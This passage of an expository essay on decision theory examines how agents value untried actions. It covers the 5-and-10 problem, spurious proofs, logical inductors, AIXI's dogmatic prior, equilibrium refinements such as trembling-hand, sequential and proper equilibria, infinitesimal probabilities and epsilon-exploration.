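The argument is valid, and the agent never believes anything false. The statement about the 10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent doesn't take the 10 because it has proved the statement. More thinking time doesn't help, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

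Demski and Garrabrant admit that the design is lopsided, because finding a proof can only lead this agent to take the 5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both bills pay and act on the first one it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10 here, since the genuine proof is very short. But if we rewrote the world's program to pay the same amounts in a much more roundabout way, the genuine proof would get longer. The spurious proof could stay short because it doesn't depend on the added complications, so the agent would find it first.

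One known remedy, the chicken rule, makes the agent take any action that it proves it won't take. This prevents the agent from being certain about its choice, so it provides no method for reasoning about an action that contradicts the agent's source code. Most theories of counterfactuals don't cover this case either, because they deal with things that could have happened, and here the alternative is logically impossible.

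### Bets that never settle

An agent that works with probabilities instead of proofs can make the same mistake. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant considers an agent that takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which programs called traders bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that bet well gain money, which gives them more influence on later prices.

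The agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly. Each time, it looks up the market's expected payoff for each bill, conditional on taking that bill, and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. Traders influence these expectations through conditional contracts, which are bets that the market cancels if the condition turns out to be false.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to set the expected payoff of the 5 at 5 and that of the 10 at, say, 0. The agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on the contracts about the 5, because they were accurate, and the market cancels the contracts about the 10. The trader therefore keeps all its money and can do the same in the next round. Other traders may know that the 10 pays 10, but the market cancels their contracts too, so they earn nothing by being right and never become rich enough to outbid the first trader. The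 decision markets described earlier have the same weakness when the decision maker never takes one of the actions.

This argument shows only that some logical inductors would mislead the agent. In the discussion below the post, one reader asks whether a single very rich trader is representative. The reply is that logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to study the worst case. Another comment points out that the market can solve this particular problem if it obeys propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But logical inductors are meant for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

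The discussion also covers a repair that forces the market to give each action at least some small probability. This doesn't work because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10, and raising the market's probability for that action doesn't settle any bets.

### The dogmatic prior

The trap can arise even without the ratio formula. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI is a Bayesian agent that starts with a universal prior, which gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward. It treats an environment as a program that takes the agent's action as an input, so it can predict what any action would lead to without dividing by the probability of taking it.

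Leike and Hutter prove that a badly chosen universal prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy at all, such as "always go left". Call the policy π, and let ξ be the mixture of all the environments, weighted by some ordinary universal prior. The construction adds an environment ν that punishes disobedience. It behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts to give a reward of 0 and does so forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new mixture is

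ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because it includes ξ and therefore every environment in it. (The two weights don't have to add up to 1, since only their ratio matters here.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The odds between them therefore stay at 1 to ε, so ν has probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has probability ε/(1 + ε). If the agent departs from π, it gets no reward in ν and an average reward of at most 1 in ξ, because 1 is the maximum on Leike and Hutter's scale. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. As long as ξ predicts that following π will bring more than ε, the agent follows π.

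Suppose going left always gives a reward of 5, going right gives 10 on average, the highest possible reward is 20, and ε is 0.01. After a million lefts, the agent still thinks there is a 99% chance that going right would ruin it. Even if it assigned the remaining 1% to right always giving 20, it would value going right at only about 0.2, compared with 5 for going left. The agent goes right only if its prospects under π become so poor that it has little to lose. In this example, the expected reward from going left would have to fall below 0.2, and a smaller ε would lower that threshold.

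Bad priors do much less harm to an agent that only makes predictions. Changing the universal prior can add at most a fixed number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence, because the agent sees the right answer after each prediction. AIXI sees the outcomes of only the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee holds for it.

AIXI's definition allows the dogmatic prior, although nobody would choose it on purpose and it has to be constructed for the particular policy it keeps the agent following. Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of agreement on how to choose a natural universal prior. They suggested adding exploration or making the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know.

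The dogmatic agent behaves much like the pessimistic learners described earlier, but it believes the punishment would happen, whereas a pessimistic learner can treat a low score as a precaution.

### Equilibria with false beliefs

Game theorists have studied the same situation among several players. In what the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine call a self-confirming equilibrium, every player does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes.

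Suppose a shopkeeper earns 5 in one town and could instead open a shop in another. The owner of the existing shop there could share the market, which would give the newcomer 10, or start a price war, which would give the newcomer 0. The owner would share, but the shopkeeper expects a price war and stays away, and so never sees evidence against this belief. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best reply to what the others would actually do. Staying away is not a best reply, because opening the shop would pay 10 rather than 5.

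Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer developed a related idea, subjective equilibrium, for players who learn over repeated games. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend it to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings and choose by EDT. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, including beliefs about how closely its choices match those of other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if their initial beliefs give the true world a positive probability (a "grain of truth").

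A grain of truth does not guarantee correct beliefs about untried actions. The dogmatic prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one if it is computable, but the agent still never discovers what would happen if it went right.

Beliefs about other agents can go untested in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will do the same. But an agent that always defects never sees what its copy does when it cooperates. If it believes the copy would defect anyway, playing more games will not change that belief. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but their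 convergence result is for the subjective kind, which is based on the agents' beliefs.

### Taking the answer from a causal model

One way to avoid the problem is to stop conditioning on the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces P(S | A) with the probability of S on the supposition that the agent brings A about. In Fusco's example of the difference, learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. If an agent is certain that its action has no causal influence on a state, supposing the action leaves the probability of that state unchanged.

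This handles the simple version of the 5-and-10 problem. If an agent is sure that the 10-dollar bill is genuine and that its choice doesn't affect this, CDT assigns a value of 10 to taking the bill, even if the agent is certain it will take the 5-dollar bill.

But the agent has to get its causal beliefs from somewhere. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives CDT's expected utility as

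the sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. Suppose the agent considers two such hypotheses. According to one, taking the 10 pays 10, and according to the other, it pays 0. If the agent gives the first a probability of 0.4, the 10 is worth 4 and the agent takes the 5. Both hypotheses predict the same payoff from the 5, so the probability stays at 0.4. Had it started above 0.5, the agent would have taken the 10 and learned the truth. CDT always gives the 10 a value, but the value may be wrong forever.

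A defender of CDT can answer that causal knowledge carries over between situations. An agent that has picked up other banknotes knows what happens when it picks one up, even if it has never touched this one. This is a real advantage, and it works like the smoothness assumptions that let analysts extend a log to neighboring cases. It helps less with an action unlike anything the agent has done. The dogmatic agent would also reject the comparison, because it believes that this particular departure leads to punishment.

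For a program, using a causal model means replacing its own output in the world with a different one. If we replace the agent's output with "take the 10" in the two-program example, the agent gets 10, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this looks easy because we wrote the problem and can see where the agent ends and the world begins. The agent cannot see that boundary from inside. If the world also contains a copy of the agent, the model has to specify whether the copy's output changes too.

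Under CDT, too, an agent's predictions about its own choice can affect how it evaluates its options. In a well-known example that Fusco discusses, Death's appointment book names either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will collect a traveler who goes to that city. The traveler cannot change the book but regards their choice as almost perfect evidence of which city it names. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the causal value of going to a city is about 10 × (1 − the probability of going there), so Damascus looks better as the traveler becomes more certain of going to Aleppo.

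The opposite can happen too. Fusco imagines someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that they would go. Staying is then worth $10 times the probability of staying, and going is worth $15 times the probability of going. A person who starts out 75% sure of staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75.

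Under a standard theory of deliberation by Brian Skyrms, the person becomes steadily more confident that they will choose the option that looks better. They end up certain that they will stay and get 10 dollars, and they value the trip to Secaucus at 0. That value is correct, because the predictor has left nothing there. But a person disposed to go would have found 15 dollars.

Fusco prefers a version of CDT that can disregard a temporary loss. As the probability of going increases from 25%, the person's overall expected payoff first falls from about $6.60 to $6, then rises to $15. EDT recommends the trip from the start, as long as the person gives it a positive probability. At probability zero, the ratio formula again gives 0/0.

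### Refusing to predict one's own choice

The other way to reject the problem is to hold, as Spohn and Levi do, that a deliberating agent shouldn't have probabilities for its options. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this the strong thesis and uses "weak thesis" for the view that rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks that even this weak thesis is too strong, because something can have probability 0 and still be possible. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, for example, it is logically possible that the share of heads never settles at one half, though the probability of this is 0. Levi therefore requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility. This keeps the 10 available to an agent that gives it probability 0, but the ratio formula still gives 0/0.

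Spohn's first argument for the strong thesis concerns bets. We can usually measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they would bet on it. But a diner who prefers white wine to red by the equivalent of 4 dollars would accept a bet that costs 10 dollars and pays 15 if they drink red, because they could then drink red and gain 5. They would decline a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, even though the odds are the same, because a gain of 2 isn't enough to make red worthwhile. Their choice depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability.

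Levi's argument also uses bets, but has a different conclusion:

1. Suppose an agent prefers option a to option b, and someone offers a bet that pays 100 dollars if the agent chooses a.
2. The agent should be willing to pay any price up to 100, because it can take the bet, choose a and get the money back.
3. If probabilities are betting odds, the agent must therefore be certain that it will choose a.
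4. An option that the agent is certain it won't take is no longer available to it, so b drops out.
5. The same reasoning removes every inferior option. The rules of rational choice then have nothing left to exclude.

Levi gives up the probabilities to avoid this result. He claims that an agent who has them can't also use them to calculate expected utilities, which makes them useless, though he does not claim that having them would be incoherent.

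Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if unsure of swerving. Similarly, an agent unsure of choosing a has reason to avoid a 100-dollar bet that can at best break even. Levi replies that an agent in full control of both choices has no room for such doubt.

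Rabinowicz and Hájek both conclude that the mistake is treating probabilities as betting odds. Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had bet a million dollars on it. A bet can change the probability it was supposed to measure, and bets on one's own choices often do. Hájek also denies that rational agents must be certain that they will choose rationally, or that people who are certain they won't do something are unable to do it.

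Spohn argues more simply that probabilities for one's own acts have no role in deciding, since an agent should choose the act it likes best, however likely that act is. Rabinowicz replies that such probabilities can at least save effort, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that one will almost certainly reject. That is often sensible, but it can also lead into the trap, because an agent that never thinks about the 10 cannot correct a mistaken value for it. The case of the traveler between Damascus and Aleppo is another objection to Spohn, since what CDT recommends there depends on how likely the traveler is to choose each city.

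The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for some events other than the agent's own acts. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is also his probability of going there. The thesis therefore implies that he can have no view about how likely she is to worry until he has decided.

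Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, allows agents to predict their choices but denies that the predictions bind them. He argues that people are free to believe what they want about what they are about to do, because these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of their actions. An agent sure of taking the 5 could just as well become sure of taking the 10, and would then be right. Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree largely about terminology.

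*Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a related distinction between two ways of knowing one's future. In its example, scientists who have implanted a thought-controlling chip in a volunteer say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk but hasn't decided to take it. A decision also gives someone a view of their future, but that view is based on reasons for acting rather than on evidence. If an agent is certain it will take the 5 because it has decided to, it must already have had some reason to prefer the 5, and that reason can't come from the certainty.

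These accounts may free an agent from its prediction, but they don't determine what value it should assign to taking the 10. An agent in the second row of the table is free to take the 10 but believes it would get nothing. A program that knows its own source code also can't easily follow Levi's advice, because standard Bayesian theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what the program will choose.

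Refusing to assign the probability also leaves the ratio formula without a denominator. Rabinowicz answers that EDT needs only the probabilities of an act's consequences given the act, not the probability of the act itself. An agent could have these conditional probabilities without assigning the act a probability, provided that it could fill in the missing probabilities without breaking the ratio formula wherever the act's probability is above zero. This gives the 10 a value, but the condition is easy to meet. An agent that believes it would get nothing from the 10 meets it, and so does one that expects 10 dollars. Hájek likewise prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from a ratio, which makes the value of an untried action well defined but leaves open what that value should be.

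## The trembling hand: values as limits of small mistakes

Game theorists can give an untried action a value by supposing that an agent might take any action by mistake, with a small probability called a tremble. They work out what each action is worth, then let the probability of mistakes shrink to zero. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea for a different purpose, to rule out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

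### A threat nobody would carry out

The shopkeeper in the earlier example stayed out of a second town because of a false belief that the owner there would start a price war. Suppose instead that the owner really plans to start one. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives payoffs for a game of this kind:

| What happens | Newcomer's payoff | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 1 | 3 |
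| Newcomer enters, owner shares the market | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomer enters, owner starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the owner to plan a price war. The newcomer would lose 1 by entering, and the owner gains nothing by dropping a plan that never takes effect. But if the newcomer did enter, the owner would do better to share. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) explain in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that a player can plan a bad move at a point reached with probability zero and still maximize their expected payoff. The same is true of the agent in the 5-and-10 problem, because its overall expected utility is 5 whatever value it assigns to taking the 10.

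Suppose the newcomer means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The owner's expected payoff is 3(1 − ε) + ε if it plans to share and 3(1 − ε) if it plans a price war. When ε is 0.01, these payoffs are 2.98 and 2.97. Sharing is always better by ε, however rare the mistake, so the price-war equilibrium fails the test. The equilibrium in which the newcomer enters and the owner shares passes, because entering remains best unless the owner starts a price war by mistake more than two-thirds of the time.

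Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, turned this into a definition. The players' strategies form a perfect equilibrium, now often called trembling-hand perfect, if some sequence of strategies has these properties:

1. Every available move has a probability above zero.
2. The probabilities approach those of the original strategies.
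3. At every decision point, each player's intended move is a best reply to every set of strategies in the sequence.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided that the players never forget what they knew or did.

### Taking the 10 by mistake

Jessica Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, says that an agent certain to take the 5 gets "complete garbage" when it conditions on taking the 10. If the agent instead has any positive probability ε of taking the 10, and is sure of the payoff, it values the 10 at exactly 10, as calculated earlier, so the limit as ε goes to zero is also 10.

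We have to divide ε by ε before letting ε go to zero. With the values computed this way, the agent takes the 10. Once the agent is certain that it will take the 10, the same procedure values the 5 at 5, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

These trembles are imaginary, so unlike real exploration, they provide no new evidence. The earlier agent that valued the 10 at 4 because it doubted the payoff does so for every ε, so it still takes the 5. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent still expects punishment for going right, because its model predicts punishment even when it goes right by mistake. Taking the limit removes the division by zero but doesn't change the agent's other beliefs.

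### Mistakes that shrink at different speeds

The 10 was easy to value because only one kind of mistake could lead to it. Consider again the agent that always goes left unless something goes wrong. Suppose that left pays 5, and that right pays 10 if the agent merely slips but 0 if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. If a slip has probability ε and damage has probability δ, and they never happen together, the value of going right is

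10 × ε / (ε + δ)

Both probabilities go to zero, but the limit depends on how quickly each one does:

| Probability of damage (δ) | Value of right in the limit |
|---|---|
| ε² | 10 |
| ε/4 | 8 |
| ε | 5 |
| 4ε | 2 |
| √ε | 0 |

In every row, the agent ends up certain that it will go left. The value of right can still be anything from 0 to 10, depending on the relative rates of the trembles. If δ alternates between ε/4 and 4ε as ε shrinks, the value alternates between 8 and 2 and has no limit.

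The rates can also decide whether an equilibrium survives. In a three-player game of Selten's that Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, Ann moves first and can either call on Cara or pass to Ben. Ben can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or call on Cara. Cara doesn't know who called. The payoffs to Ann, Ben and Cara, in that order, are:

| Who calls on Cara | Cara goes up | Cara goes down |
|---|---|---|
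| Ann | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one equilibrium, Ann passes, Ben ends the game and Cara plans to go up. Nobody calls on Cara, but her plan still matters, because Ben would call on her if she planned to go down. If p is the probability that Ann called on her, Cara expects 1 − p from going up and 2p from going down, so she should go up only if p is at most 1/3.

Neither Ann nor Ben means to call on Cara, so p depends on how likely each is to slip relative to the other. If they are equally likely to slip, p approaches 1/2 and Cara should go down. If Ben is three times as likely to slip as Ann, p approaches 1/4 and Cara should go up. This equilibrium qualifies under Selten's definition, which requires only that some sequence of trembles supports it.

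The game also has an equilibrium in which Ann calls on Cara, Cara goes down, and Ben plans to end the game if he gets a turn. Ben's plan is poor, since he would get 4 by calling on Cara and only 1 by ending the game. Selten's earlier test, subgame perfection, requires an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand alone. It misses Ben's error because Cara doesn't know who called on her, so the part beginning with Ben's turn can't stand alone. Allowing for trembles reveals the error, because any chance that Ann passes by mistake gives Ben a reason to plan to call on Cara.

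### Restricting the mistakes

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) makes the players' beliefs explicit. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every point where someone might have to move, including points nobody expects to reach. Each move must be best given the beliefs, and the beliefs must be consistent, meaning they are the limits of the beliefs produced by a single sequence of trembles.

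Consistency requires two players who both learn that Ann has slipped, but not how, to agree on how likely each kind of slip was. They also can't take her slip as a reason to doubt that Ben will follow his strategy. But consistency doesn't restrict Cara's p, because any value from 0 to 1 can result from some sequence of trembles.

A sequential equilibrium requires the moves to be best only in the limit, whereas Selten's perfect equilibrium requires them to be best all along the sequence. Every perfect equilibrium is therefore sequential. Hillas and Kohlberg cite a proof that the converse also holds except for special payoffs, and Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* extends the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium. The justification for consistency is less settled. Kreps and Wilson tried to derive it from simpler principles, but Kreps and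 Garey Ramey later found a fatal flaw in the derivation. Hillas and Kohlberg think that later work makes consistency look more natural than Kreps and Ramey suggested.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, restricts the trembles directly by making costly mistakes much rarer than cheap ones. If one of a player's strategies has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, and ε then goes to zero. To see the effect, take a game from Hillas and Kohlberg and imagine that the newcomer can open a large shop or a small one. The owner sees that a shop is coming but has to respond before learning its size. The newcomer's payoff comes first:

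| Newcomer's choice | Owner starts a price war | Owner shares |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Large shop | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Small shop | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

A price war is the owner's best reply to a small shop, and sharing is the best reply to a large one. Suppose the newcomer stays out because the owner plans a price war. This equilibrium is perfect, because we can choose trembles that make a small shop twice as likely as a large one, but it isn't proper. Against a price war, the newcomer gets 1 less from opening a large shop than from staying out, and 2 less from opening a small one. The small shop is the worse mistake, so it must become vastly less likely than the large one. The owner should therefore expect a large shop and share, and the newcomer then does better to open a large shop and get 4.

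The answer can also depend on how we describe the choice. Suppose the newcomer first decides whether to enter and then chooses the shop's size. A large shop pays more than a small one whatever the owner does, so even a sequential equilibrium now requires the newcomer to choose the large shop after entering. The owner expects this and shares, and the newcomer enters. Splitting the decision in two leaves the available outcomes unchanged but eliminates the equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out.

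Proper equilibrium compares only mistakes by the same player, so it doesn't determine whether Ann or Ben is more likely to slip. It also ranks mistakes by how much payoff the player would lose. The players have to know those payoffs already, so it can't help an agent that is trying to find out what an untried action is worth.

### Other ways to write down the limit

We can record the result of a tremble without describing the sequence that led to it. Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, start from conditional probabilities and can define them even when the condition has probability zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three main rules. An event has probability 1 given itself. The probabilities of events that can't happen together add up. And if V is part of X, and X is part of U, then

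P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U)

The last rule is the ratio formula without the division. Let U include everything that might happen, let X be taking the 10, and let V be taking the 10 and having 10 dollars. For an agent certain to take the 5, the rule becomes 0 = P(V | X) × 0, which is true whatever P(V | X) is. A Popper function can therefore assign taking the 10 a value of 10, but another can assign it a value of 0 and still satisfy the rules.

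Lexicographic probabilities, which Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed in 1991, are ordered lists of probability distributions. An agent compares two options using the first distribution and consults the next one only to break a tie. In van Damme's entry game, the owner's first distribution might make it certain that the newcomer stays out, and the second might make it certain that the newcomer enters. Planning a price war and planning to share are both worth 3 under the first distribution. Under the second, the price war is worth 0 and sharing is worth 1, so the owner plans to share. If the owner sees the newcomer enter, they discard the first distribution and use the second.

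The third method gives an untried action an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. If ε is infinitesimal, the probability of having 10 dollars given that the agent takes the 10 is again ε/ε = 1. Differences in how fast the trembles shrink become differences in the size of the infinitesimals. In the cosmic-ray example, if a slip has probability ε and damage has probability ε², right is worth 10, apart from an infinitesimal difference. A lexicographic list would put slips in the second distribution and damage in the third. If both have probability ε, they have equal weight in the second distribution and right is worth 5.

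How far these methods are equivalent depends on what we want to preserve. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*, call Popper functions, lexicographic probabilities and a specific kind of infinitesimal probability "in a good sense interchangeable". Halpern is more cautious. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, every lexicographic list matches some infinitesimal probability that ranks all bets with real-valued payoffs the same way. Popper functions match only those lists in which each later distribution covers states that the earlier ones rule out.

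Suppose that heads has probability ½ + ε and tails ½ − ε, with ε infinitesimal. An agent would rather win a dollar on heads than on tails, but would switch to tails if its prize were larger by any positive real amount. A Popper function can't represent this preference, because it treats the two probabilities as equal. Lexicographic lists can also fail when there are infinitely many states. If every whole number is equally likely to be picked, each can have the same infinitesimal probability, but Halpern shows that no lexicographic list ranks all the resulting bets correctly.

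Infinitesimal probabilities can also differ in ways that affect no choice. Suppose two mistakes each have probability ε. They are independent if they happen together with probability ε², but not if that probability is ε³. In Halpern's example, both cases lead to the same ranking of bets.

Critics of infinitesimal probabilities also object that they disrupt ordinary limits. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on normally approaches 1, but every term is below 1 − ε, so the sequence never gets within ε of 1. In the hyperreals and the surreals, two well-known number systems that contain infinitesimals, an ordinary infinite sequence converges only if it eventually stops changing. This is a problem for decision theory, because the expected utility of an action with infinitely many possible outcomes is normally the limit of a sum.

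The hyperreals also require an arbitrary choice. Mathematicians can construct them from sequences of real numbers, using a rule that determines which sequences count as equal. If the value of going right alternates between 8 and 2 as the trembles shrink, it has no limit, but some versions of the rule make it 8 and others make it 2.

Halpern avoids the convergence problem by defining limits separately for the real part of a number and for each power of ε, but preferences can then change abruptly in the limit. Suppose one event has probability 1/3 − 1/n and another has probability 1/3 − ε. A bet on the second event is better for every whole number n ≥ 3, but in the limit the first event has probability 1/3, so a bet on it is better. Neither problem arises in the simple 5-and-10 problem, where a sequence of ordinary probabilities is enough.

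### Was it a slip?

Selten thought of trembles as real mistakes, since even very rational players are never perfectly rational. Hillas and Kohlberg mention another interpretation, in which the small probabilities represent a player's uncertainty about what the others will do. The choice of interpretation affects whose mistakes a player should consider.

In one of their examples, from Jean-François Mertens, two people agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss decides who makes it. The right decision gives both 10, and a wrong one gives 0 to the person who made it and 1 to the other. Someone who trusts themselves to choose correctly has no reason to vote for the other. But in any perfect equilibrium, at least one of them does, because someone who is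 at least as likely to err as the other prefers to let the other decide.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, also note that Selten's concept can allow such inadmissible strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids them by having players allow for other players' mistakes but not their own later ones. That doesn't help in the 5-and-10 problem, because the 10 gets its positive probability from the agent's own mistake.

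It is also unclear what players should conclude from a surprising move. In Selten's chain-store paradox, as Van Damme describes it, one owner plays the entry game in many towns, against a different newcomer each time. The owner should share in the last town, so there is no reputation to protect in the town before it, and the same reasoning works back to the first town. If the owner has started ten price wars in a row, a newcomer who treats them as unrelated slips should still enter, but most people would stay out. Several economists explain this by adding a tiny probability that the owner actually prefers price wars. While many towns remain, the owner would then fight any newcomer who entered, so newcomers stay out.

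A single move can raise the same question. Suppose Ann can end a game with 3 for each player or pass to Ben. Ben can end it with 1 each or pass back to Ann, who then chooses between 0 each and 2 each. Under the standard analysis, if Ann passes at the start, her pass is a slip and Ben should pass back, because Ann will choose 2. But Ann has given up 3 for at most 2. If Ben thinks she is more likely than not to blunder again, he should take the 1. Hillas and Kohlberg point out that Ben's answer doesn't affect a rational Ann, who takes the 3 either way. The second player's answer matters more in games where we can tell whether the first move is irrational only by working out what would follow it.

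Under forward induction, players interpret a surprising move as part of a sensible plan whenever they can. This can conflict with proper equilibrium. In the game with two sizes of shop, suppose we swap the newcomer's payoffs in a price war, so that a large shop earns 1 and a small one earns 2. If the newcomer expects a price war, the small shop is now the smaller mistake. Under Myerson's rule, the owner should therefore expect a small shop and start a price war, so staying out is a proper equilibrium for the newcomer. But a small shop never earns more than 2, while staying out earns 3. Only a large shop could earn more than that, so an owner who thinks the newcomer acted deliberately should expect a large shop and share.

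An agent can ask the same question about its own untried action. If the agent that always goes left imagines going right, it might treat the move as a slip, which makes going right worth 10 in the cosmic-ray example, or as a sign of damage, which makes it worth 0. If it usually acts for good reasons, it might instead conclude that it must have discovered something good on the right, and so overestimate the value of going right.

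## Epsilon-exploration: really taking every action sometimes

An agent explores when it takes an action other than the one that looks best, to see what happens. In epsilon-exploration, it does so at random with a small fixed probability ε. The agent really takes the action, unlike in a tremble, which is imaginary, so it bears any bad consequences and gets a record of the result.

The record of what happens after exploratory actions can correct beliefs that trembles don't change. Suppose Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent explores by going right, which it believes will end all its rewards. If it later receives any reward, it knows the belief was false, but if the belief was true, it will never receive a reward again.

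### Repairing the 5-and-10 problem

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers using exploration to fix the agent that takes its beliefs from a betting market. That agent kept taking the 5 because a rich trader priced the 10 at 0 and the market canceled every bet about the 10. The fixed agent first checks the market's probability that it will take each bill. If the probability for either bill is below ε, the agent takes that bill. Otherwise, it takes the bill with the higher expected payoff.

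The rich trader can no longer keep its bets about the 10 from being tested. When the market becomes too confident that the agent will take the 5, the agent takes the 10. The bets about the 10 then settle, and the rich trader loses money to traders who knew what the 10 pays. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

With ε at 0.02, the agent takes the 5 about once in 50 rounds, at an average cost of 10 cents a round. An ε of 0.001 cuts the cost to half a cent, but the agent then needs about 100,000 rounds instead of 5,000 to collect 100 records of the bill that looks worse. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that small probabilities also magnify errors. EDT divides one probability by another, so an error of 0.001 in the first becomes 0.05 when the agent divides by 0.02, and 1 when it divides by 0.001.

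### Exploring into an action and choosing it

An exploring agent can take the same action deliberately or as a random exploratory step, and the consequences may depend on which it was. Suppose two business partners each earn 3 a month while they cooperate, and either can earn 5 in one month by cheating. If the cheating was an accident, the other partner forgives it and they go back to earning 3. If it was deliberate, cooperation ends and both earn 1 a month from then on. Over ten months, cooperating throughout earns 30, cheating once by accident in the first month earns 32, and cheating deliberately in the first month earns 14. If an agent has cheated only while exploring, its expectation conditional on cheating is well defined, but its records support a figure of 32, which is the value of cheating by accident.

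The two kinds of choice also differ in how well others can predict them. In an example of Garrabrant's, the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus, which grows with a predictor's confidence that the agent will take the 5. The predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. In a simplified version, the bonus is 100 × p, where p is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5. With ε at 0.02, the payoffs are:

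| Bill the agent usually takes | p | Payoff from the 5 | Payoff from the 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.98 | 103 | 108 | 103.1 |
| The 10 | 0.02 | 7 | 12 | 11.9 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 earns more than eight times as much as one that usually takes the 10. But in both rows, taking the 10 pays 5 more than taking the 5 in any round, because exploring doesn't change the bonus. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and ends up in the second row. A smaller ε doesn't help, because the difference is 5 for any ε.

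The agent's records are accurate, because once the prediction has been made, taking the 10 does earn 5 more on any single occasion. But a rare, random exploratory action never changes what the predictor expects, so the records don't show the benefits of reliably taking the 5. Garrabrant notes that the same agent would learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent can't foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent earns more from them than from cooperating. The agent then defects more often, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up defecting.

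A predictor that foresaw exploration would remove this problem. In the example with the bonus, taking the 5 would then yield 105 and taking the 10 would yield 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5. But perfect foresight can also prevent an agent from exploring. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. *Stuck exploration* considers an agent that faces this situation repeatedly and has to learn from experience. Suppose the agent plans to explore by refusing to pay the next time it reaches town. A driver who predicts perfectly will leave it in the desert every time, so it never gets to refuse.

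### Learners in a world that responds to their policy

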